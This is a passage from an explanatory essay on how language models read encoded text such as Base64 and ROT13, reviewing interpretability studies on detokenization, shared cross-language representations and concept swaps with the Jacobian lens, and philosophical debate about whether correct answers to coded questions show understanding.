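In a larger model, the next step after recognition would be to join the fragments of code into words. Models constantly do something similar with plain text, because tokenizers split rare words into several tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to 2022, when Elhage and colleagues proposed that a model's first layers map multi-token words to a single meaning, a process they called detokenization.

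In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model recovers a word from its fragments by splitting words that normally form one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They used a version of the logit lens that identifies the current word instead of the next one. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the hidden state at the last fragment started to match the original word from about layer 8. At layer 15 it matched in more than 80 percent of cases. The match faded in later layers, possibly because the model had moved on to predicting the next token. The model also recovered words with a typing error, such as two swapped letters, but only about 40 percent of them at the best layer.

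The logit lens matches a hidden state to single tokens, so it can't identify a word that always takes several. Kaplan and colleagues instead inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into the prompt "Repeat this word twice". With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the right word 64 percent of the time. For about 23 percent of the words, the model failed to repeat the word with a hidden state from any layer.

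Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, changed the model's hidden states and observed the effect. They found pairs of split words in which the model assembled one well and the other badly. For example, it recovered "poor" from "po" and "or" but mostly failed to recover "error" from "err" and "or". They then copied the output of attention at the last fragment from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across more than 6,000 such pairs, copying this output at the model's second layer closed 53 percent of the gap between the failed run and the successful one. No other single component had as large an effect.

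In other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", only the second fragment differed. Copying the attention output then had almost no effect, but copying the output of the feed-forward step again closed 53 percent of the gap. Attention evidently brings a signal about the earlier fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines the two. In words of up to six fragments, the middle fragments pass the signal along. The same pattern appeared in all 12 models tested, within the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers.

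A coded word could go through the same process. In "Jung vf gur pncvgny", the last fragment of "pncvgny" might combine information from the others, and the feed-forward step might then supply "capital", just as it supplies a rare English word. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that models tend to recognise the beginning of a word before the whole word, so they might also recognise a coded word from left to right. But neither Kaplan and colleagues nor Busigin and Pinter tested codes, and their results on damaged words suggest that the process depends on familiar pieces.

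Whether a model can reassemble a word also depends on where the word is split. Llama 2 assembled "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but failed with "advance" and "d". It instead predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". Base64 hides the boundaries between words, which ROT13 leaves visible. If the model uses this machinery for Base64 at all, it probably has to convert the characters first, which leaves fewer layers for everything else.

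### A network built for ciphers

Decoding is easier to observe in a network that does nothing else. Shen and Smith (2025) trained ALICE, a small network with 12 layers and 85 million weights, to solve cryptograms, the newspaper puzzles in which every letter stands for another. There are 26! ways to assign the letters, or about 4 × 10²⁶. ALICE receives the coded text without the key and outputs the whole plain text after a single forward pass.

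The task is harder than reading ROT13 because ALICE must work out a new substitution each time. It often makes five or more errors on texts of fewer than 30 characters, which is unavoidable because such short texts can have several solutions. At about 75 characters, more than 90 percent of its solutions contain at most one error. Training on about 1,500 different ciphers was enough for ALICE to solve new ones, but a version trained on 1,000 did not generalise. ALICE can't have memorised the ciphers in the test, so it must have learned a general method.

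Shen and Smith applied the network's output step to each layer, as in the logit lens, to see how the solution develops. The early layers produce common letters, the middle layers turn some of them into common words, and the last layers produce a coherent sentence. They also trained simple probes to extract the text from each layer, then counted how often single letters and longer sequences occurred. The single-letter counts resembled those of the true text even in early layers, but the counts of longer sequences matched only in later layers.

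The early layers may still not have identified each letter, because a guess can contain the right proportion of e's and put many of them in the wrong places. Guesses about letters limit which words are possible, and a partly legible word can show that an earlier guess was wrong, much as it does when people solve cryptograms.

This order is the reverse of what Gross and colleagues saw when a model wrote in code, where a whole word appeared first and then broke up into letters. That is what one would expect if models build words from letters when reading a code and split words into letters when writing it. But ALICE has several advantages over a language model that reads code. Each of its tokens is one letter, each position can attend to later letters as well as earlier ones, and the network averages the hidden states of all copies of the same coded letter before the output step. A chat model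 receives text in irregular fragments and can attend only to earlier ones. It also needs some of its layers to find the answer, whereas ALICE can use all 12 for the code.

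## Whether encoded and plain text share one internal representation

The model's coded reply about Paris led Ng to hypothesize that the reading layers convert any format into a common form, the middle layers work on that form, and the writing layers turn the result into whatever format the reply needs. Ng thought it unlikely that the model had learned geography separately in English and in Base64. If the hypothesis is right, the model should represent "What is the capital of France?" in nearly the same way in English, Mandarin and Base64, but only in the middle layers.

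A rough formula makes the claim more exact. After any given layer,

hidden state ≈ common part + content part + format part

The common part is the same for every text, the content part depends on the text's meaning, and the format part depends on the language or code. Ng hypothesizes that, in the middle layers, a sentence and its encoded form have the same content part. The format part can't disappear altogether, because without it the model couldn't reply in that format.

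The main alternative to the shared-representation hypothesis is that models process encoded text separately from plain text, for example by linking memorised coded questions to coded answers. A model could also share only some of its processing between the two formats. Researchers can compare hidden states to see whether the parts that represent content are similar across formats, but they have to change those parts to test whether later layers use them.

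### Earlier work on languages

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues studied a similar question about human languages in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They tested whether Meta's Llama 2 models, which learned from text that was about 90 percent English, use English as an intermediate step when they work in other languages. One task was to translate a French word into Chinese. For "fleur", the answer is 花, so the English word "flower" appears in neither the question nor the reply.

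The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer. In roughly the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word was likely. The English word became likely in the middle layers, and the Chinese word became more likely than the English one only near the end.

The model may translate everything into English and back. Wendler and colleagues preferred another explanation, that the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words because English dominated the training. The logit lens can't easily distinguish the two, because it converts every hidden state into tokens, and a concept without a language would still appear as the nearest word. The English words that the lens showed before models wrote in a cipher are ambiguous for the same reason.

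*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, which Wu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, extended the idea to arithmetic, program code, images and sound. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain connects regions specialised for different senses. Wu and colleagues found that matching content in different formats produced similar hidden states in the middle layers, and that the logit lens often showed related English words there. When they added a direction derived from English words to the hidden states while a model was writing Spanish or Chinese, the sentiment of the text shifted accordingly.

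Neither study tested Base64 or a cipher. Their results make Ng's hypothesis plausible, since a model that can represent French, arithmetic and pictures in a common form might do the same with a code. But models see a lot of French in training, and they receive its words as familiar tokens. With Base64, a model must first recover the words from fragments.

### Comparing hidden states

Evan Maunder tested Ng's hypothesis by giving a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 and comparing the hidden states layer by layer. The states became similar in the early layers, stayed similar through the middle and separated again near the end, as the hypothesis predicts.

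The measure was cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A high score can be misleading when all the vectors have a large common part. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. The first score is high only because both vectors have 10 as their first component.

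The hidden states of language models often have such a common part, and it can hide which of the other parts matters more. In the following invented example, the first number in each vector is the common part, the second is the content and the third is the format:

| Text | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| Question about Paris, in English | (10, 1, 2) |
| Question about Paris, in Base64 | (10, 1, −2) |
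| Recipe, in English | (10, −1, 2) |
| Recipe, in Base64 | (10, −1, −2) |

The Paris question and its Base64 form have a raw similarity of 0.92. This is not strong evidence for a shared representation, because the Paris question and the recipe, both in English, score 0.98. After we subtract the mean of all four vectors, the first pair scores −0.6 and the second 0.6. In this example, the model groups texts by format rather than by content.

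A test needs more than one sentence, so that the experimenter can check whether two versions of the same sentence are more alike than two unrelated sentences. Subtracting the mean wouldn't fix a test with only one sentence. With two versions of that sentence, the corrected similarity is always −1, and with three, it averages −0.5 if the corrected vectors are equally long. Maunder's result is a promising observation about Base64, but it can't show that the similarity came from the sentence's meaning.

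Ng's larger comparison, published in 2026, used 64 sentences in eight languages and five models. In the middle layers, the hidden states of sentences with the same content in different languages were more alike than those of sentences in the same language about different things. Language mattered more near the first and last layers. This comparison is much better evidence of a shared representation than a single high similarity score, because a component common to all the hidden states would raise the similarity of both kinds of pair.

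Ng also compared English descriptions with the same content written as program code and in LaTeX, a notation for mathematical formulas. These formats differ from English more than French does, but they are not substitutes for Base64 because they can have characters in common. The formula for kinetic energy, for instance, contains an m, a v and a 2 in both LaTeX and Python, whereas Base64 would not preserve any of these characters. The larger study did not include Base64, so Maunder's one sentence is still the only direct evidence from similarity that plain and encoded text share a representation.

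### Running the same layers twice

Ng had earlier tried to find the middle layers by repeating them. Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, has 80 layers. Ng made a version in which the hidden states pass through layers 45 to 51 twice before continuing to layer 52. This brings the total to 87 layers without adding new weights, and Ng did no further training. The modified model scored higher than the original on five of six benchmarks.

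Ng took this as support for the three-part division. If the middle layers work on a common form, layer 45 should be able to use the output of layer 51, and a second pass would give the model more steps to work on the problem. Repeating a layer that converts text into the common form should be harmful, because its input would already be converted.

But a model may still work when layers are repeated for a simpler reason. Each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the hidden state usually changes gradually. The output of layer 51 may resemble the input of layer 45 enough for the second pass to work, even if the model doesn't represent different languages or codes in a common form.

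Tolerance alone would explain unchanged scores, but not higher ones. The gains suggest that extra processing in these layers is useful, although some of the gains might be luck. An 80-layer model has 3,240 possible blocks of consecutive layers, and anyone who tests enough of them will find some that do well by chance. Ng reduced this problem by using two short tests, one of arithmetic and one of judging emotions, to choose the block before running the six benchmarks.

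Even if the gain is real, it is little evidence about codes, because the benchmark questions were in ordinary text. A more relevant experiment would give the repeated-layer model the same questions in English and Base64. If Ng's hypothesis is right, repeating the middle layers should help with both versions, provided the model can read the code. If repeating early layers helped only with Base64, that would suggest that the model needs more steps to read Base64 than English.

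### Swapping one concept for another

The best evidence that middle layers share concepts between formats comes from experiments that change a concept and check whether the answer changes with it. The Jacobian lens, Anthropic's corrected version of the logit lens, makes these experiments possible. The previous formula multiplied a hidden state by two matrices, *J* and *W*, whose product gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The "spider" vector is the direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

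To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each vector a hidden state contains and exchange the amounts:

*c* = *V*⁺*h*

*h*(new) = *h* + *V*(*c*(swapped) − *c*)

Here *h* is the hidden state, the two columns of *V* are the vectors for the two words, and *V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, extracts the two amounts, *c*. If a hidden state contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap changes it to 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the state the same. The researchers make this swap at every token position in a range of layers and let the model continue.

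In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It normally answers 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6.

Across 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, the same swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54 percent of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

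The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, Anthropic's researchers also swapped the answers and compared the layers at which each kind of swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

A shared representation should also work for many kinds of question. In another test, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's. The test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, with 12 swaps for each. The model ranked the answer that fit the replacement first in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

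The success rate varied widely by category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, as did 34 of 96 swaps of months and animals combined, but none of the 48 number-word swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. The model may work with small numbers in another part of its hidden states, or the lens may have the wrong vectors for them.

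### From one language to another

Those swaps used English questions with English or numerical answers. One example in the same study comes closer to Ng's hypothesis. The researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小, "small", and the model answered 大, "big". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped these words for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, "long".

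Changing a concept identified by its English name therefore changed an answer in Chinese. The lens also showed the word "Chinese", which fits the idea that the model represents a reply's content separately from its language.

Another possible explanation is that the vectors for "big" and 大 overlap, which is likely because the words have similar meanings and often lead to similar continuations. Removing "big" might then remove some of 大, and adding "long" might add some of 长, even if no later step translates the English concept. The timing test could help settle this, but the researchers report its results for questions with an unstated intermediate concept, not for this example.

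The researchers also found parts of the model that combine a concept with a language. They split the model's feed-forward steps into features, much as Bricken and colleagues did with the one-layer model, and used the lens to see what each feature responds to and what it adds to the hidden state. One feature responds to "water" in several languages together with common French words, and adds the beginning of "eau" (water). Other features do the same for "amour" (love) and "jeu" (game).

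These features resemble the last stage of Ng's hypothesis. A model that writes Base64 could in principle have a feature that responds to the concept of water and to signs of Base64, and adds `d2`, the first two characters of "water" in Base64. Such a feature could also explain how Gemma wrote Base64 without the English word appearing at the final position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not report such a feature for any code.

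### Where the middle layers begin

Several measurements in the study divide the model's layers into three parts, much as Ng does. In about the first 38 percent of the layers, the lens readings are mostly noise. From there to about 92 percent, they show concepts that persist from one token to the next, and after that they mainly predict the next token. The layers Ng repeated in Qwen2-72B lie between about 56 and 64 percent of the way through, well within the middle part. The comparison is loose because Claude and Qwen are different models, and the boundaries may differ.

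The boundary at 38 percent could be an artefact of the lens, so the researchers also looked for it without the lens. They took 40 sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of the vectors for two countries, using 16 pairs of countries and varying the proportions. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about the 38 percent mark, it was usually close to one country or the other, and a small change in the mixture could switch it between them.

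This supports the idea that the early layers interpret the input and later ones use the result. But a coded word might not be ready at the same point, because the model may need several layers just to combine its fragments, whereas a mixed country vector enters as a single token.

### The part of a hidden state that matters

The concepts that the lens can identify make up a small part of the hidden states. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, Anthropic's researchers built a vector for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers also held the first part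 fixed.

Similarity alone doesn't show whether encoded and plain text share the representation that later layers use. Cosine similarity compares entire hidden states, so two formats could have very similar states because they match in the parts that hardly affect the answer. Their states could also differ overall and still share the small part that later layers use. The similarity tests of Maunder and Ng can't distinguish between these cases.

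The model also does some of its work without that small part. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and, while it processed the question, swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its hidden states. The effect depended on the task:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
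| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

The switching test used a Spanish passage with a French sentence in it. The model used the swapped concept to answer questions about the language, but it used some other representation to write Spanish and to notice French. The results were similar across eight passages.

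To compare the two kinds of representation directly, the researchers also showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that it was Python. The word "python" became more prominent in the lens, but a separate measure of whether the model was reading Python hardly moved. Real Python code moved that measure strongly. Tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters gave the same pattern.

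A model may likewise have both a word-like concept of Base64, which it uses to name the code, and a different representation, which it uses to write in it. Replacing "Base64" with "ROT13" in the middle layers might change its answer to "Which code is this?" without changing the code it replies in. The results also count against the strongest version of Ng's hypothesis, in which all the work passes through one common form. Routine tasks, such as continuing a passage, seem to need the word-like part of that form much less than questions that require the model to combine facts.

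### Criticisms of the lens

The Jacobian lens is an approximation, and critics have questioned how much its results prove. Because the method averages over many texts, its vector for a concept may include irrelevant material and miss part of the concept. These errors matter more when researchers swap concepts than when they only read them, because a swap adds the errors to the hidden state along with the concept.

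The restriction to single tokens also affects swaps, which work much less often when a concept's name takes several tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a variant for longer words that avoids this drop. With it, swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which was impossible with vectors for the first fragments of the names. But the variant sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the intermediate steps.

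A related criticism is that the English words appearing when the model works in Chinese may exaggerate how far it relies on English. English tokens are common in training and may have larger output vectors, which would push them up the list of candidates. This wouldn't explain why swapping the English words changed the Chinese answer, although the overlap between "big" and 大 might explain it.

Outside tests have had mixed results. In a reproduction with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate concept and swapping the answer worked about equally well for some questions. For those questions, the concept swap might be changing the answer directly. In another test, on two small GPT-2 models, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token in all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and in 22 of 23 in the larger one.

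The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than it seems. Anthropic's researchers also found that the lens predicted Claude's next token less well than the logit lens did, but they don't consider this a fault because the lens is meant to find intermediate concepts. However, it also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting later tokens, which should have suited it better. The two models in that test are small by current standards, with at most 355 million weights, and may not form such concepts reliably. These results are a reason to check the lens on each new model before using it to study a code.

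### The one encoded task

Only one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used encoded text. The researchers weakened the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 by removing the ten most active lens vectors at each position, then tested it on 14 tasks, including decoding a Caesar cipher. They left alone the tokens that the model was already likely to output, so that the change would affect its internal processing rather than just block the answer.

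With the vectors removed, Sonnet 4.5 decoded the cipher much worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did with nothing removed. It also did much worse on translation and on questions with an intermediate step. But it still judged the sentiment of a text, answered multiple-choice questions and found an answer in a passage almost as well as before, even when the researchers removed the vectors from the widest range of layers.

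Decoding a Caesar cipher therefore seems to depend on word-like concepts in the middle layers, as translation does. This doesn't show that a coded sentence and its plain form share a representation. Removing ten vectors at every position affects many concepts at once, and the model may have needed those concepts for different purposes in different tasks. For example, it may have used them to guess likely words from the part of the message it had already decoded, as GPT-4 seemed to do when it turned "owl" into "own". The task also only required the model to transcribe the message, not to answer a question.

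The paper reports no experiment with Base64 or ROT13, and no swap of concepts while the model was reading a code.

### A swap in Base64

The missing experiment would use the spider question in both plain text and Base64. In Base64, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" becomes `VGhlIG51bWJlciBvZiBsZWdzIG9uIHRoZSBhbmltYWwgdGhhdCBzcGlucyB3ZWJzIGlz`. An experimenter would first confirm that the model completes both versions correctly without tools or written reasoning, then replace its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" in each and compare the answers.

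The spider question is a better choice than the Paris one. A model could have memorised the coded Paris question along with its answer, but the word "spider" doesn't appear in the spider question in any form, so the model has to read enough of the code to identify the animal. Removing the lens vectors also had little effect on simple factual recall, so a question with an intermediate step is more likely to depend on the concepts the experimenter can swap.

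The possible results would have different explanations:

| Plain question after the swap | Base64 question after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | Later layers use the same concept for both formats |
| 6 | 8 | The model answers the coded question by another route, or the swap missed the relevant layers |
| 6 | Neither | The swap disrupted the reading of the code |
| 8 | 8 | The swap doesn't work for this question, so it can't test the hypothesis |

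A single success would prove little, so the experiment would need many questions. It should compare how often swaps work in each format, using only questions that the model answers correctly in both. If swaps worked for about 70 percent of the plain questions, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, and for nearly as many of the encoded ones, this would be strong evidence for Ng's hypothesis, especially because the vectors come from ordinary text, with no adjustment for Base64.

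A lower success rate would be harder to interpret, since swaps of number words failed even in plain English, perhaps because the lens had the wrong vectors. The experimenter should therefore check how strongly "spider" appears in the lens for the coded question and try the swap in different ranges of layers. Swapping two unrelated concepts, such as "violin" and "piano", would show whether any change of that size disrupts the model's reading of the code.

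The same experiment could measure how many extra layers the model needs to read the code. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. If "spider" appeared ten layers later in the Base64 question than in the plain one, we could estimate that reading the code takes ten extra layers. A long delay would support the idea that models fail to answer questions in codes they can transcribe because they run out of layers.

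To include the writing layers, the experimenter could also ask for the answer in Base64. The correct reply would change from `OA==`, which encodes 8, to `Ng==`, which encodes 6. The experimenter could then check whether the result holds for ROT13, which keeps word boundaries, and for a newly invented code, which the model can't have memorised any of.

Anthropic has published the code for the lens, and Neuronpedia offers it for several open models. The experiment also needs an open model that can answer two-step questions in Base64 without writing out any intermediate steps, which is harder to find. If a swap worked in such a model, it would show that the same internal concept guides the answers to plain and coded questions, though it would leave open whether such a concept amounts to meaning.

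## From correct answers to understanding

Even if the spider experiment worked in Base64, we wouldn't know whether the model understands the question, because people mean different things by "understanding."

In one sense, understanding something means being able to use it reliably and flexibly. A pupil understands the idea of a capital city if she can name some capitals, explain why New York isn't one and say what would have to happen for Lyon to become one. Understanding in this sense depends only on performance, so a good enough set of questions could settle whether a model has it.

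In another sense, understanding depends on how a model produces its answers. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and they look for those connections inside the network. In their terms, a model has conceptual understanding if it links the many forms in which a thing appears to a single internal feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it links features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, or keeps track of a changing situation. It has principled understanding if it has found a compact rule behind many facts and no longer needs to memorize each one.

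People also use "understanding" to mean knowing what words refer to. Someone who understands "Paris" in this sense knows that it refers to a city on the Seine, as well as which words tend to go with it. On this view, a system might handle every sentence about Paris correctly and still not understand the word.

Kim's *Understanding Is Not a Scalar* treats conscious experience as one of three dimensions of understanding. The other two are how well a system's internal states capture the structure of the world and how much access the system has to those states. A system can have a lot of one and almost none of another, so we can ask whether a model understands a coded question in the other two senses without settling whether it feels anything.

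### The argument

An argument from coded questions to understanding might go like this:

1. The model correctly answers the same question in very different forms, such as English and Base64.
2. It can do this only by separating the content of the question from its form.
3. To use content separated from form is to understand it.

If all three premises are true, the model understands the question.

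People who lean towards this conclusion rarely spell out the steps. In *LLMs Understand Base64*, Hartmann uses the word "understand" on the basis of a few correct answers, and Sweigart and Erziev use it similarly. All three may mean only that the model can read the code. Ng goes further, saying that the model "appears to genuinely think". Ng hypothesizes that the reading layers remove the format before the middle layers work on the question, which is in effect a version of the second premise.

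### How much a correct answer shows

No model answers equally well in every form, and models do better with familiar ones. GPT-4, for example, undid a shift of three but not a shift of two. This weakens the first premise less than it seems to, because when a model fails to read a code, its understanding of the question isn't tested. Similarly, someone who has never learned Morse can't follow a message in it but may understand the same message perfectly in print. The argument requires only that the model correctly answer a fair range of questions, each in two or three very different forms.

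A more serious doubt is whether even the correct answers mean what they seem to. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. The researchers call a minimal set of questions a keystone if no human could answer all of them correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Models may misunderstand in ways that no human does, and then a keystone proves nothing about them. If *f* is the model's interpretation of a concept and *g* is the correct one, the model has "potemkin understanding" when

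*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in the keystone, but *f* ≠ *g*

The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Even when the definition was right, they failed 40 percent of the time to produce an example that met given constraints, and just as often to edit an example as asked. They were also wrong about 28 percent of the time when judging whether something was an example of the concept. The reported failure rate for these judgements is 55 percent because it is scaled so that guessing, which is wrong half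 the time, counts as 100 percent.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the researchers tested no people. Students often memorise a definition that they can't apply, so a correct definition may be a poor keystone for humans too. The critic also halves all three rates, arguing that the doubled scale inflates them. But Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the rate for judging examples, so the two figures of 40 percent should not be halved. Even with the halved figures, the critic doubts that people would fail 20 to 30 percent of the time.

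The critic is more favourable to a second test, which measures whether a model's answers are consistent. The model produces an example or a non-example of a concept, then judges it in a separate query. A score of 0 means the answers are always consistent, and 1 means they are no more consistent than chance. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own output about a third of the time. The average was 0.22.

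Newer models may not be much better. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Converted to the earlier study's scale, the models' average was 0.11 when they had to produce a valid example and 0.33 when they had to produce an invalid one. The two studies tested different concepts, so the comparison is rough.

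Agreement with oneself is also no guarantee of being right. In a medical test, Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors. A model can hold a wrong idea steadily. Nor do people always agree with themselves. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared what models and people say distinguishes two emotions with what their other responses imply. For models the correlation was as high as 0.55. For people it was 0.06, and few would conclude that people don't understand anger or fear. (The study covers only emotion concepts.)

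These results don't refute the first premise, but they limit what we can conclude from it. A correct answer to a coded question about France doesn't show that the model has a coherent concept of a capital city, any more than a correct answer in English does. To show that, an experimenter would have to ask many questions about the concept and check that the answers are consistent, both within each code and between codes. For example, a model might call Canberra a capital in English but deny it in Base64, and testing in only one of them wouldn't reveal the inconsistency.

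### An ordinary decoder in front of the model

Anyone can write a one-line program that decodes Base64 and put it in front of a model that can't read the code. Seen from outside, the combination answers coded questions exactly as well as the model answers plain ones:

model(decode(coded question)) = model(plain question)

The program removes the code without regard to content, so it decodes nonsense as accurately as a question about France. A system can therefore answer in both forms even if its parts have only separated a text from its code, and not content from form in the sense that the second premise requires.

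Base64 preserves the exact wording of a text, so "What is the capital of France?" and its coded form contain the same words in the same order. "Which city is France's seat of government?" has much the same content in different words. Paraphrases and translations therefore test more directly than codes whether a model can separate content from wording. If a model already answers the plain question, a correct answer to the coded one is further evidence only that something decoded it. This seems to be a sound objection to inferring understanding from behaviour alone.

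The position of a decoder can't make the difference to understanding, even though the model learned to decode and does so in the same layers that find the answer, instead of relying on a separate decoder. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work differently, for example by translating each English sentence into an artificial language before drawing inferences from it. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. By the same reasoning, converting Base64 before doing anything else doesn't count against a model's understanding. But doing the conversion internally doesn't count in its favor over a model with a separate decoder either, if both then process the question in the same way.

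A learned decoder can provide evidence about a model's internal organisation, especially if it feeds a representation that the model also uses for plain text. For Base64, the direct evidence of such a shared representation so far is a comparison of one sentence. Beckmann and Queloz describe convincing evidence for other forms of input. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. It reaches its strongest activity only when the bridge is present, so it isn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which shows that the feature affects what the model does.

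Another feature responds to eyes, including the colon in the face ":)" and the lines of code that draw eyes in a graphics program. This comes closer to a code, because a colon looks nothing like the word "eye". A feature for spiders would have to pass the same tests in Base64. It should respond to "spider" wherever the word falls in the three-byte groups that Base64 encodes, but not to other encoded words, and changing the feature should change the model's answer. A model with many such features would have conceptual understanding as Beckmann and Queloz define it. That would still leave open whether the feature means "spider" as the word does for us.

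### ROT13 as half a turn

A cipher's rule is also something a model might understand. ROT13, for example, uses modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, with 26 letters instead of 12 hours.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small network that learned modular addition with 113 in place of 26, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers found that it had come to represent numbers as positions on circles and to add them by combining rotations, with the formulas from school trigonometry:

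cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

If the alphabet is arranged in a circle, a shift of three rotates it by three places and ROT13 rotates it by half a turn. GPT-4's results varied unevenly across shifts, which shows that it didn't treat ciphers as rotations when it answered without writing out the steps.

Training also pushed the small network strongly towards the rule. It penalised large weights, which favoured one compact mechanism over memorised sums, and the network had nothing else to learn. Large models usually develop what Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism puts the sum at roughly 92, others compute its last digit, and together they give 95. A model could read Base64 with a similar mixture.

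In work on syllogisms that Beckmann and Queloz cite, models had a mechanism that correctly followed the logical form, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound often overrode it. The word "only" in the second premise is therefore too strong. Several mixtures of mechanisms could produce the same correct answer, and an experimenter has to look inside the model to find out which one did.

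Beckmann and Queloz distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which a model acquires in training and then applies, from "fluid" understanding, which lets it find a new principle while working on a problem. Reading Base64 would at best show crystallized understanding. Working out an invented cipher from three examples, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly did in written reasoning, is closer to fluid understanding.

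### Content or word statistics?

Even if a model's middle layers represent Paris in the same way whatever the code, a sceptic about the third premise can say that this "content" is only a summary of the words that occur near "Paris" in web text. On this view, the model would have separated a word's statistics from its spelling but would understand the city no better than before.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) gives the sceptic some support. In this study, 21 language models listed properties of abstract concepts, as people had done in earlier experiments. The models produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer properties that concern inner states, such as feelings. The models' lists matched one another well but matched people's poorly, and larger models' lists were no closer to people's. However, when models rated concepts instead of listing properties, their answers were reasonable,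 and two of Google's Gemma models had internal features that tracked the categories in the ratings. So the properties a model lists don't fully show what it represents.

Word statistics can also carry a good deal of information about the world. Kim cites a finding that Llama 2 models, which learned from text alone, represent the latitude and longitude of places in a simple form that researchers can read off. Kim's general condition for capturing the structure of the world is roughly

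similarity between the internal states for A and B ≈ relation between A and B in the world

If the relation is distance, the state for Paris should be closer to Lyon's than to Helsinki's. Word statistics that met this condition for thousands of towns would be a kind of map.

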